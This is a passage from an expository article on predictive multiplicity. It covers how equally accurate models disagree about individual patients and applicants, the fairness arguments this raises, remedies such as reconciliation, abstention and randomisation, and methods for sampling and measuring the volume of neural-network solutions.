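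This fits the earlier result that two models with few errors can disagree on only a few cases, but the evidence comes from only two tasks and one design. Predictions for some patients can also become less consistent with a larger network. Of the 156 breast ultrasound images, 34 went from disputed to unanimous with the larger network, and 14 went from unanimous to disputed.

The paper proposes that hospitals run several networks on each image and accept a diagnosis only if all the networks agree. A clinician would decide the remaining cases. In tests with groups of two, five and ten networks, the diagnoses the networks agreed on were correct more often than those of single networks. Larger groups left more cases to the clinician. The researchers did not study how well clinicians decide these cases or whether patients would be better off.

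A weakness of this proposal is that a clinician who sees only disputed X-rays would never see the errors that the networks share. The networks were wrong about 17% of the time, but any two disagreed only 3–4% of the time, so they must have shared most of their mistakes. They may have agreed so often partly because they shared their training images and most of their starting weights.

### Whether the patient is simply hard to predict

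One could attribute models' disagreement about a patient to the patient's uncertain future, which no choice of model can change. Riley and colleagues distinguish this irreducible, or *aleatoric*, uncertainty from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model and which better data or methods can reduce.

A patient's outcome can be very uncertain even when models agree closely about the risk. In the full heart-attack data, the model explained only about 21% of the variation in who died, yet the refitted models gave nearly the same risks. Models can also disagree widely about a person whose true risk is fixed. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, where everyone's true risk was known, one person's was about 50%, but models built on samples of 100 people gave estimates from 14% to 85%.

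The objection is stronger for patients very close to a threshold. If a patient's true risk is right at a 10% threshold, tiny differences between good models will put her on either side of it. Neither decision is clearly wrong, because the threshold is meant to mark roughly where treatment becomes worthwhile. In the 2020 experiment by Pate and colleagues, models built on 10,000 women differed very little in *net benefit*, which weighs correct decisions to treat against unnecessary ones across the population. But the objection does not apply to a woman whose estimates range from 4.4% to 16.3%.

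Two models can also disagree while both are right on average. Suppose half the patients in a group smoke and have a 14% risk, and the other half don't smoke and have a 6% risk. A model that ignores smoking predicts 10% for everyone, the correct average. A model that includes smoking predicts 14% for smokers and 6% for the rest, which is more informative for each patient. Pate and colleagues call this the *reference class problem*, because a patient's risk depends on which other patients we compare her with.

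New data can help distinguish these explanations. If the disagreement comes from a small sample, it should shrink as researchers add similar patients. If it comes from missing information, adding measurements such as diet, physical activity or genetic data should reduce it. Pate and colleagues had none of these in their records.

If the models differ in their assumptions, researchers can test them by following the patients on whom the models disagree. Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients a ten-year disease risk of 10% and another gives the same patients 5%. About 100 should develop the disease in that time if the first model is right, and about 50 if the second is. Chance would typically change these counts by only seven to ten patients. The patients have to come from a recent period, or the test will miss the downward trend in disease, and the researchers must account for people who leave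 the study or start taking statins. For a disputed ultrasound image, a biopsy could show which networks were right. If experienced radiologists also disagree about the image, it may not contain enough information for any network to give a reliable answer.

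## Whether an arbitrary prediction is unfair, and what can be done

A loan applicant who learns that an equally accurate model would have approved her may feel that the bank treated her unfairly. Her complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An equally good model would have decided her case differently.
2. Nothing about her explains why the bank used the model that rejected her.
3. A decision with serious consequences for someone needs a reason.
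4. So the bank wronged her.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas made an influential version of this complaint in 2022. They called the problem a "crisis of justifiability", as quoted in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Their example, summarised in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024), comes from American credit law. Lenders must justify refusing a loan, which is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved it. Black, Raghavan and Barocas also saw a benefit in having many accurate models, because a developer can choose one that is fairer, more robust or easier to interpret.

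### Whether the other model is equally good

If a class of models is very flexible, almost any rejected applicant could point to a model in it that would have approved them. To support a complaint of unfairness, that model must be one the bank might plausibly have deployed.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one can be improved. If the models give clearly different probabilities to many people, data on those people's outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and the developer can then correct it. They attribute predictive multiplicity to developers staying within a fixed model class, such as linear classifiers, when the corrected model may lie outside it.

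If this argument is right, some applicants can instead complain that the bank could have found out which model was wrong and didn't try. But the argument concerns disagreements about large groups, so it doesn't guarantee anything to a particular applicant, who may be one of the few people about whom the corrected models still disagree.

### Reasons about a person and reasons for a model

The bank can usually give the applicant a reason about her, for example that her debts are 60% of her income. But it may have no reason for using a model that gives debt so much weight when an equally accurate one gives it less.

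Many rules that people accept have the same weakness. Two versions of a mathematics exam can test students equally well, even though different students would pass each one. Nothing about a student who fails by one mark explains the choice of questions. Few people would say that the examiner wronged him if everyone sat the same exam and the examiner chose the questions in good faith. The comparison works less well for a bank that has trained 100 models and knows that 45 of them would approve the applicant, because an examiner rarely has such direct evidence that a result depends on luck.

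Lotteries challenge the premise that serious decisions need reasons. Meyer and colleagues note that people usually see a lottery as a fair way to divide a limited resource. Those who lose get no reason except the draw, even when the resource is a place at a good school. But a court doesn't have to detain one defendant because it releases another, and few people would think it fair to draw lots for a cancer diagnosis. People therefore have the strongest claim to a reason when a decision in their favour would take nothing from anyone else.

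Where places are limited, an applicant also has to explain why she is entitled to the model that favours her. In the admissions data of Lee and colleagues, two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, of whom 7,166 scored higher under one model and 7,139 under the other. Switching models would therefore have raised about as many scores as it lowered.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity is not a failure of the provider, because it follows from how models learn and from the fact that perfect accuracy is usually impossible. They still consider the arbitrariness highly problematic when the decision has substantial consequences. A bank can't prevent equally good models from existing, but it can check how many of its applicants are affected and decide what to do about them.

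### Rejection by every employer

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule is a more serious wrong when many organisations use it. Meyer and colleagues give an example from Creel and Hellman's 2022 work in which each employer has its own peculiar hiring criteria. If one employer rejects an applicant for a poor reason, she suffers little harm, because she can apply elsewhere and someone will eventually hire her. But if all the employers buy the same screening software, they will all reject her for the same poor reason.

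Suppose 40% of equally good screening models would give an applicant an interview, and she applies to ten employers. If all ten use the same model, picked at random from the good ones, there is a 60% chance that nobody interviews her. If each employer independently picks its own model at random, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. She gets four interviews on average in both cases, but with a shared model she gets either ten or none.

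This effect is called *outcome homogenisation*. Ganesh and colleagues cite work by Bommasani and colleagues showing that shared components can be enough to cause it, even if the systems aren't identical. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that using the same recruiting software can also hurt employers, who may hire worse people than if each had used its own.

Creel and Hellman are concerned about people who are shut out everywhere but would have had a chance if the organisations had chosen differently among equally good rules. Excluding these people serves no purpose that another rule would not have served as well. The concern doesn't cover everyone who is shut out everywhere, because a justified rule can also have that effect. A surgeon who has lost her licence can't work at any hospital, and few people would call that arbitrary.

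The argument also covers cases with only one organisation. A prisoner can't apply to a competing parole board, and a taxpayer can't choose another tax authority. When such a body uses an arbitrary model, the effect is the same as when employers share hiring software.

### How people judge it

Meyer and colleagues tested whether multiplicity makes a model seem less fair to the public. They analysed answers from 358 American adults, each of whom read about one of eight uses of AI, such as tumour detection, tax audits or airline seat upgrades. Participants rated the system's fairness on four seven-point questions. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but gave different answers in some cases, and rated the system again.

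The average rating hardly changed (p = 0.70). In an exploratory analysis, ratings of the system's outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system at all rose by 0.13. According to the paper's abstract, respondents think multiplicity threatens the fairness of outcomes. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small changes, especially since the reported test only compared the two changes with each other. Participants never learned that a decision about themselves depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the ratings.

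Participants had much firmer views about what to do when two models disagree. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected methods. They chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that option was offered, and a random decision 27.9% of the time when that was offered. They preferred training a more complex model to the average alternative and disliked the usual practice of keeping one model and ignoring the other.

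### Whether a different score changes the decision

The complaint assumes that a different prediction would have led to a different decision. The admissions experiment described at the start tested this on 19,545 applications. Where the two models' scores differed, about 4.4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.21).

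Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant, in which case a large difference could still matter. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and no score led automatically to admission or rejection.

The paper tested this by grouping applicants by the gap between their two scores, and it reports no consistent pattern. However, its table seems to reverse the signs for applicants whose higher score came from the first model. For example, among those with a gap of three points, officers admitted 5.3% when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one, but the table lists the effect as negative. With the signs corrected, when officers saw the higher score, they admitted a larger share of applicants with gaps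 of two or three points, whichever model the score came from, and a smaller share of those with gaps of one or five. An effect that reverses as the gap grows may well be noise. But about 6,100 applicants had a gap of two or three points, so the experiment is weaker evidence against an effect than the paper suggests.

Scores have had more influence in other institutions. Lee and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk scores in Virginia courts, where higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, although judges were lenient towards young defendants whatever their score. But in a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. The effect of an arbitrary score therefore has to be measured separately for each institution.

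### Choosing by a second criterion

A developer can reduce the arbitrariness by deliberately choosing among accurate models. The bank can then say that it chose a model because the model had the smallest racial gap, or because staff could explain its decisions. This reason still concerns the model, not the applicant. Many models may also remain to choose from, as when Marx and colleagues still had 102 after adding a fairness criterion.

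Making a model fairer between groups can make its individual predictions more arbitrary. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long and colleagues found that methods that optimised only accuracy and group fairness could increase predictive multiplicity. For example, suppose a lender has to approve 50 more people from one group to equalise approval rates, and 200 people in that group have almost the same score. Two training runs could pick largely different sets of 50 from those 200 without changing the accuracy or approval rates that the lender reports. Long and colleagues therefore proposed checking arbitrariness alongside accuracy and fairness.

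Changing the permitted inputs can have a similar effect. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier research at the same university found that removing race from algorithms that rank applicants made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. Removing race also made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

A developer might also use the freedom to choose among models to find one that merely looks fair. Meyer and colleagues observe that choosing the fairest model is typically not a well-defined task, because fairness has several definitions and some are incompatible. In the Catalan prison data, giving each prisoner the lowest score nearly closed the gap in false positive rates between groups but left the gap in false negative rates unchanged. A developer who published only the false positive gap would mislead readers. To make this harder, a regulator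 could require developers to name their fairness measure before comparing models.

### Averaging and abstaining

Averaging many models makes an applicant's score more stable but hides the disagreement among them. If the approval threshold is 0.50, an applicant with an average score of 0.49 gets a rejection that looks like any other, even if nearly half the models would have approved her. Meyer and colleagues warn that this makes the decision harder to challenge. The bank could avoid that problem by recording how the models split.

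Abstaining when too few models agree makes the disagreement visible. If a person then decides those cases, this remedy is the closest to what the survey participants wanted. Participants generally disliked methods with an extra cost, but a small cost made no clear difference to their choices for tumour detection, access to a health care plan and decisions about employees on probation.

The system that Cooper and colleagues built would abstain for almost half of the people in the COMPAS data, which would eliminate much of the saving from automation. Meyer and colleagues suggest averaging first and sending only the remaining disputed cases to a person. They also point out that developers often don't specify what happens after an abstention. If a bank does nothing when its system abstains, the applicant doesn't get the loan.

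Human reviewers can be arbitrary too. If two loan officers would decide a disputed case differently, the applicant's result depends on which officer gets her file instead of which model the bank trained. Research cited by Lee and colleagues suggests that human review can reduce racial disparities or add to them. In Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff who used an algorithm to screen calls referred Black and white children for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

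### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues try to remove the disagreement. Their procedure takes two models that predict probabilities and finds the people for whom the predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, ε. It splits these people into two groups according to which model gives the higher probability. Using data that neither model was trained on, it then compares each model's average prediction for each group with the group's actual share of positive outcomes.

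Suppose a bank has such data on 10,000 past borrowers, and ε is 10 percentage points. The models agree about 8,000 borrowers and disagree about the other 2,000.

| Borrowers | Model A | Model B | Actually repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (1,000 people) | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Group 2 (1,000 people) | 40% | 60% | 45% |

Model A is off by 15 points in group 1 and 5 points in group 2, and for model B it is the other way round. If the models make the same predictions for the other 8,000 borrowers, they have the same average squared error, so the bank can't choose between them on accuracy. But their predictions for group 1 are 20 points apart, so at least one of them must be off by 10 points or more, whatever the true rate is.

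The procedure corrects the largest error, weighted by the size of the group. In this example there is a tie, and it can start with model A in group 1. It subtracts 15 points from model A's prediction for everyone in that group, which lowers the prediction from 70% to 55%. The reduction in the model's average squared error is

share of people in the group × (size of the correction)² = 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225

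The models are now five points apart for group 1. The same step for group 2 lowers model B's prediction from 60% to 45%, again within five points of the other model's, and the procedure stops. Both models are more accurate than before, and their predictions no longer differ by more than 10 points for anyone.

The procedure has to end, because every correction lowers the squared error by at least αε²/16 and the error can't fall below zero. Here α is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree. The minimum reduction is so small that the proven limit on the number of steps is very loose. With α at 5%, ε at 10 points and two models that each start with a squared error of 0.2, the limit is 12,800 steps. The amount of data needed also depends on α and ε, but not on the complexity of the models. Halving ε takes about four times as many cases, and halving α takes about eight times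 as many.

### What reconciliation leaves open

Agreement between two models does not show that they are right. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The weather records would look the same whether each day really had a 50% chance of rain or the rainy days had been chosen at random before the start of time, making each day's true probability 0 or 1. If another forecaster made better predictions, the records would show this, but without one there is no basis for rejecting the 50% forecast. Someone who distrusts a reconciled model can likewise propose a third model, and Roth and colleagues extend the procedure so that the same reserved data can settle a very large number of such challenges.

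They also discuss an objection from a person they call Kasey, about whom the reconciled models still disagree. Kasey objects that he gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They answer that few people are in his position, so an organisation can have a panel of experts review his case or give him the benefit of the doubt. This policy is reasonable, but it is a separate remedy that the mathematics doesn't require.

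Du, Ngo and Wu, whom Lee and colleagues cite, found that two models can agree on probabilities almost everywhere and still lead to substantially different decisions. In the example, if the bank approves everyone with at least a 52% chance of repaying, it approves all of group 1 under model A, which estimates their chance at 55%, and rejects all of them under model B, which estimates it at 50%. These are the same decisions as before the correction. With a threshold of 60%, reconciliation removes the disagreement, and the bank rejects all 1,000 people under either model.

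### Correcting a whole pool of models

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, published in January 2026, turns the idea into a practical method for many models and combines it with two others.

Its version of reconciliation starts with the pairs of models that disagree most. It accepts a correction only if the correction reduces the squared error on reserved data. Each correction moves a model partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models. In the example above, suppose the models' average prediction for group 1 is 60%. With equal weights, model A moves by half of the 15 points to the actual rate plus half of the 10 points to the average, from 70% to 57.5%. Part of the new agreement therefore comes from pulling the models towards each other, not from evidence about who repaid.

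The paper tested this on pools of 25 models for four prediction tasks. The table compares the results with those from averaging the 25 models. Disagreement is the share of cases in which two models' probabilities differ by more than five points. All figures are relative changes.

| Task | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model | Accuracy of a random model for each case |
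|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −99.7% | +0.3% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.7% | +0.4% | −3.3% |
| Moving home | −90.5% | +1.0% | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% | −4.2% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But it can't correct an error that all the models share, since it only acts where they differ.

*Local patching* is meant to correct such shared errors. For each new person, it finds similar people in the reserved data and checks whether a model's predictions for them were mostly too high or too low. If so, it shifts the model's prediction for the new person. Used alone, local patching lowered accuracy on all four tasks. The paper reports that it brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people, but the measure it used gives better scores to overconfident predictions. If 70% of similar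 people repaid, a prediction of 100% has an average absolute error of 0.30, while the correct prediction of 70% has an error of 0.42. On every task, a simple majority vote improved this measure more than local patching did.

*Outlier correction* changes the data. If the models confidently predict default for a borrower who repaid, the method can record him as a defaulter and retrain the models. This may remove recording errors and make the models more consistent. It can also remove accurate evidence about people who did better than the models expected, who are among those with the most reason to complain about an automated rejection. Using it before reconciliation left more disagreement than reconciliation alone.

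### Randomising on purpose

Jain, Creel and Wilson argue for randomisation in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). Ganesh and colleagues describe deliberate randomness as a response to outcome homogenisation. An employer could, for example, draw one of many equally good models at random for each applicant. If ten employers did this independently, the applicant in the earlier example would have a 0.6% chance of getting no interview, even if all ten had bought their models from the same company.

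This changes little for someone who faces only one decision because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, an arbitrary model and a random draw are the same gamble for her. Their participants still usually preferred the arbitrary model, perhaps because a fixed rule seems more predictable and easier to hold someone accountable for. Before seeing any list of options, many had suggested random selection for airline upgrades, and a few had suggested it for tax audits and for rebooking passengers. This fits the view that lotteries suit scarce goods better than medical diagnoses.

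Randomising can also reduce accuracy. In the table above, using a random model for each case was 1.0% to 4.2% less accurate than averaging. If a developer draws models with equal probability, the expected accuracy is the average accuracy of the pool, so the loss is small only if the models are equally accurate. For travel time, the average model was about 6.6% less accurate than the best one. The paper selected the pool by squared error, and some models in the pool would not meet a strict accuracy tolerance.

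The benefit also depends on making a separate draw for each employer. If a software company draws one model for each applicant and sends the result to all ten employers, all ten again reject an unlucky applicant.

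## Sampling and weighing the solutions of a neural network

Averaging, abstaining and randomising all require a pool of equally good models. For a neural network, that pool has to be a sample, because nobody can list the whole Rashomon set. The three main sampling methods require very different amounts of computation, and each samples a different part of the set.

### Retraining with new seeds

The simplest method is to retrain a network with different seeds and keep the copies whose loss is within the tolerance. In a case study on the COMPAS records, Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 networks. The lowest loss was 0.680, and they kept the networks below 0.685.

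Each new model requires a full training run, and many runs add little. In another COMPAS experiment, Hsu and Calmon started with 163 retrained networks and built a smaller group by repeatedly adding the network that most increased the average Rashomon capacity. Ten networks captured most of the variation in scores among all 163.

Because each run starts from different weights, retraining can reach solutions in widely separated parts of the parameter space. It also produces each kind of solution as often as ordinary training does, which makes it the right method for estimating self-consistency. It is less suited to worst-case measures such as the viable prediction range, because ordinary training minimizes the loss, while the most extreme score for a person usually comes from a network that barely meets the tolerance.

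### Pushing one person's score

Hsu and Calmon's second method, *adversarial weight perturbation*, searches for these extreme networks directly:

1. Take a trained network, one person and one possible outcome.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the probability that the network gives to this outcome for this person.
3. Move all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the probability fastest.
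4. Measure the loss on the whole data set. If it is still within the tolerance, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and record the probability.

The researcher repeats this for every outcome and every person. Suppose a network gives an applicant a 45% chance of repaying, and the search raises this to 62% before the loss reaches the limit. With an approval threshold of 50%, some network within the tolerance would approve her. (In Hsu and Calmon's version, the search stops just after the loss crosses the limit, so the steps have to be small.)

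For 1,000 people and two outcomes, the method needs 2,000 searches, and each step of each search requires measuring the loss again. But it found higher Rashomon capacities than retraining did in Hsu and Calmon's experiments, which used up to 100 retrained networks for each split of the data.

The method starts from one trained network and moves in small steps, so it can miss quite different solutions. It also builds each network for one person. Because a network has so many weights to adjust, the method may find only models that make an exception for that person, a problem George and colleagues warned about.

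### Switching off units at random

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes a method that needs much less computation. It applies dropout, which is normally used during training, to a network that is already trained. The method switches off each unit with a small probability p, or multiplies each unit by a random number close to 1. Every draw gives a slightly different network without further training. The researcher measures each network's loss and keeps those within the tolerance.

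Least-squares regression shows how the deletion probability p affects the loss. If the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, deleting a coefficient w raises the total squared error by w². Deleting each coefficient with probability p therefore raises the error on average by p times the sum of the squared coefficients. If p is 1% and that sum is 1, the average rise is 0.01, and at most one draw in ten can raise the error by 0.10 or more, because otherwise the average would be higher.

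The paper also derives a limit for neural networks, but it is very loose. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, as in the experiments, and random multipliers with a variance of 0.01, one factor in the formula is already 120, although the loss in question cannot exceed 2. In practice, researchers have to check the loss of each draw.

The experiments covered three financial and three medical data sets. Producing a model by dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining, not counting the time to train the original network. On the four smaller data sets, dropout was about 1,100 to 5,300 times faster than weight perturbation. At the same tolerance, dropout usually found more disagreement than retraining. On the bank marketing and mammogram data, it found many conflicting predictions where retraining found almost none. Weight perturbation found the most disagreement.

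The paper treats higher estimates of multiplicity as better. This is reasonable for worst-case measures, because any sample of models underestimates them. But a developer who wants to know how much the choice of random seed matters would learn more from the retrained networks, even though they disagree less.

Another of the paper's experiments shows that the dropout search is local. The researchers trained five networks of the same design, applied dropout to each, and got five different estimates of the multiplicity. They recommend deploying the network with the lowest estimate. However, five networks with about the same loss belong to the same Rashomon set, and a person's viable prediction range over that set does not depend on where the search begins. The five estimates therefore measure how sensitive each network is to small changes in its own weights. The researchers acknowledge that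 dropout may find less disagreement than retraining in very large networks, and they suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each result.

### Number, volume and frequency

None of these samples shows which kind of solution is most common in the whole Rashomon set, and "most common" can mean three things. A solution here is a region of the parameter space in which every network behaves in nearly the same way. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs and has three kinds of accurate solution. The figures are invented.

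| What the network uses | Number of solutions | Volume of each | Total volume | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the animal | 10 | 30 | 300 | 25% |
| Background | 50 | 4 | 200 | 70% |
| Memorised photographs | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 5% |

Most of the solutions memorise photographs, but the solutions that use shape fill the most volume, and training usually produces a network that uses the background. Training can favour a kind of solution with less volume because the result depends on the path from the starting weights. Training runs that start across a large area can end in a small region within it, as water from a large valley can collect in a small lake.

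Retraining measures only the last column. In 100 runs, a researcher would find about five networks that memorise, and could not tell that such networks make up 94% of the solutions.

Physicists can estimate such a count by dividing the total volume by the average volume of a region, as Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) do in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*. But randomly chosen points land in large regions more often than in small ones. In the example, half of the points would land in regions of volume 30, a third in regions of volume 4 and a sixth in regions of volume 0.1. The average volume of the sampled regions would be about 16.4, giving an estimate of only 37 solutions.

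To correct this, the researcher averages 1/volume over the same points, which gives 0.5/30 + 0.333/4 + 0.167/0.1 ≈ 1.767. Multiplying by the total volume of 600 gives 1,060, the right number. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the smallest regions. The sample could miss them if they were even smaller, so Casiulis and Martiniani fit a smooth distribution to the volumes they observe.

This method has worked for simulated packings of 64 soft disks, but Casiulis and Martiniani mention neural networks only as a future application. The correction relies on knowing that the probability of a random point landing in a region is proportional to the region's volume. A researcher who finds solutions by training cannot use it without knowing how a solution's volume is related to how often training finds it.

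### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

To find out how the two are related, researchers first need a way to measure volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Drawing random points and counting how many fall inside the region fails at far fewer dimensions. Casiulis and Martiniani tested this method on a cube by drawing 100 million points from the smallest ball that contains it. In 30 dimensions, essentially none of the points landed in the cube.

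In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around a trained network, the *anchor*, in which networks behave similarly. They mainly measure similarity with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two networks give to the possible outputs. Their usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats over a set of inputs. For a single yes-or-no prediction, this is about the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 57%. The neighbourhood contains every network reachable from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the limit.

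This is a stricter condition than membership in a Rashomon set, so the estimate describes one solution, not the whole set.

For each estimate, Scherlis and Belrose choose a random direction in the parameter space, move away from the anchor in that direction, and find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. They repeat this for many directions. In a space with n dimensions,

volume = volume of a ball of radius 1 × average of rⁿ

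In two dimensions this is π times the average of r². The formula is exact if the average runs over all directions, but an average over a small sample is usually far too low. For an ellipse that extends 100 units from its centre along one axis and 1 unit along the other, the average of r² is 100, but half of all directions give a value below 2. Only the few directions close to the long axis give large values, and a small sample can easily miss them.

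More dimensions make this much worse, because the formula raises r to the power n. With a million parameters, a direction in which the neighbourhood extends just 1% further gives a value about 10⁴³²¹ times as large. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the longest distance in the sample, and a longer one nearly always exists. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simple method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

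Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions, in which changes to the weights hardly affect the output, more often and then correcting for this. Rescaling the ellipse in the example into a circle of the same area makes the distance the same in every direction, so a single measurement is enough. Nobody knows the right rescaling for a large network, but Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter. Parameters with small gradients tend to be flat, so Scherlis and Belrose use these averages as a guide.

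The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much. The expected value of the estimate equals the true volume, and an estimate can't be negative, so the chance of an estimate being 100 or more times too high is at most 1%. So when two versions of the method give different estimates for the same network, the higher one is almost certainly closer to the truth.

Some neighbourhoods have infinite volume. For example, if a pixel is blank in every test image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability density under the distribution used to initialise the network. The result is the probability that a randomly initialised network would already behave like the trained one.

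For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. It is so small mainly because the model has about 31 million parameters. The average factor per parameter is roughly 1 in 10¹².

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller neighbourhood. They could detect the difference even when they measured it only on training images that both networks handled equally well. For most of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood became the smaller of the two after about 30,000 steps, when the network also began to do much worse on new images.

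These results fit the idea that solutions that work well on new cases take up more space. They are not conclusive, because Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far their estimates are from the true volumes. Each estimate is effectively a lower limit, so the network with the higher estimate may not have the larger volume. Both versions of the method ranked the two classifiers the same way, which makes a wrong ranking less likely.

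### How volume shrinks with the tolerance

The volume around a solution also depends on the tolerance. The *local learning coefficient*, which Lau and colleagues introduced using ideas from singular learning theory, measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller. If V(c) is the volume of nearby networks whose loss is at most c above the minimum, then for small c

V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

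and λ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and the loss w², which has its minimum at w = 0. The loss is at most c when w lies between −√c and √c, an interval of width 2c^(1/2). If the loss is instead w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, the interval has width 2c^(1/4). The coefficients are the exponents of c, 1/2 and 1/4.

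| Tolerance c | Width for the loss w² | Width for the loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller divides the first width by 100 but the second by only 10. If all n parameters behave like the first example, the coefficient is n/2. It is lower when changing some combinations of weights affects the loss less, or not at all, which is why researchers use it to measure a network's complexity.

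A solution with a lower coefficient can still have a smaller volume. If the first loss were 0.0001w², its coefficient would still be 1/2, but at a tolerance of 0.01 its interval would be 20 wide, compared with 0.63 for the quartic loss. The quartic interval would be wider only at tolerances below 10⁻⁸. Comparing two solutions at the tolerance a developer uses therefore requires the volume itself, which Scherlis and Belrose try to estimate.

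When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on divergence for Pythia, the volume shrank with it at about the rate expected for a purely quadratic minimum, with a coefficient close to n/2. Earlier studies of the local learning coefficient had found lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their value differs because they measured divergence from the anchor instead of the training loss, or because their weighting reduces the contribution of very flat directions.

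### The volume hypothesis

A network with many more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways, and many of these solutions do badly on new cases. Yet training tends to produce solutions that do well. According to the *volume hypothesis*, this is mainly because such solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the training examples. Alternatively, gradient descent, which reduces the loss step by step, may itself be biased towards them.

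Simple solutions plausibly have more volume because they constrain the weights less than complex ones do. If a network needs only three of its ten hidden units, the outgoing weights of the other seven can be close to zero, and their incoming weights can then take almost any value.

Two papers provided early evidence for the hypothesis. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of training cases at each step, behaves approximately like Bayesian sampling. On this view, training reaches solutions that fit the data equally well in proportion to how often randomly initialised networks would produce them. Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried methods that don't use gradients. One of them, Guess and Check, draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks did about as well on new cases as networks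 trained by gradient descent.

Scherlis and Belrose think that the strict Bayesian version is probably false for real networks. Even around a simple quadratic minimum, gradient descent reduces the spread of possible weights much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, and the resulting distribution is not the Bayesian one. They propose a weaker version, based on comparing two groups of solutions, A and B, with a similarly low training loss:

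chance of reaching A / chance of reaching B = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

The density of a group of networks is how much more likely training has made them, on average. The weaker hypothesis is that the volume ratio has a larger effect than the density ratio.

In the cow and camel example, shape solutions have 3 times the total volume of memorising ones, and training reaches them 5 times as often. The density ratio is about 1.7, so volume is the more important factor. Shape solutions also have 1.5 times the volume of background solutions, but training reaches them only 0.36 times as often. The density ratio here is about 0.24, which more than cancels the advantage in volume. So the hypothesis can be true for one pair of groups and false for another.

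### A test with networks that have only two values per weight

Later experiments gave conflicting results, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarise and try to reconcile them in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated Guess and Check with up to 32 training examples and found that the networks it found did worse on new cases than networks trained by gradient descent. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more training data and estimated volumes with a method from molecular physics. In many of their tests, the typical solution with a low training loss did at least as well on new cases as a carefully trained network.

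Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They could not test this with Guess and Check, which becomes too slow as the data grow. If a random network had an independent one-in-ten chance of classifying each picture correctly, fitting 30 pictures would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

They therefore used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The base version has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks, and the volume of a group is simply the number of networks in it. To estimate these numbers, they used the *Wang–Landau algorithm* from statistical physics. It keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy, and improves it by a random walk:

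1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(current combination)/g(new combination), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, stay at the current network.
3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now is by a factor f, which starts at about 2.7.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue until f is almost exactly 1.

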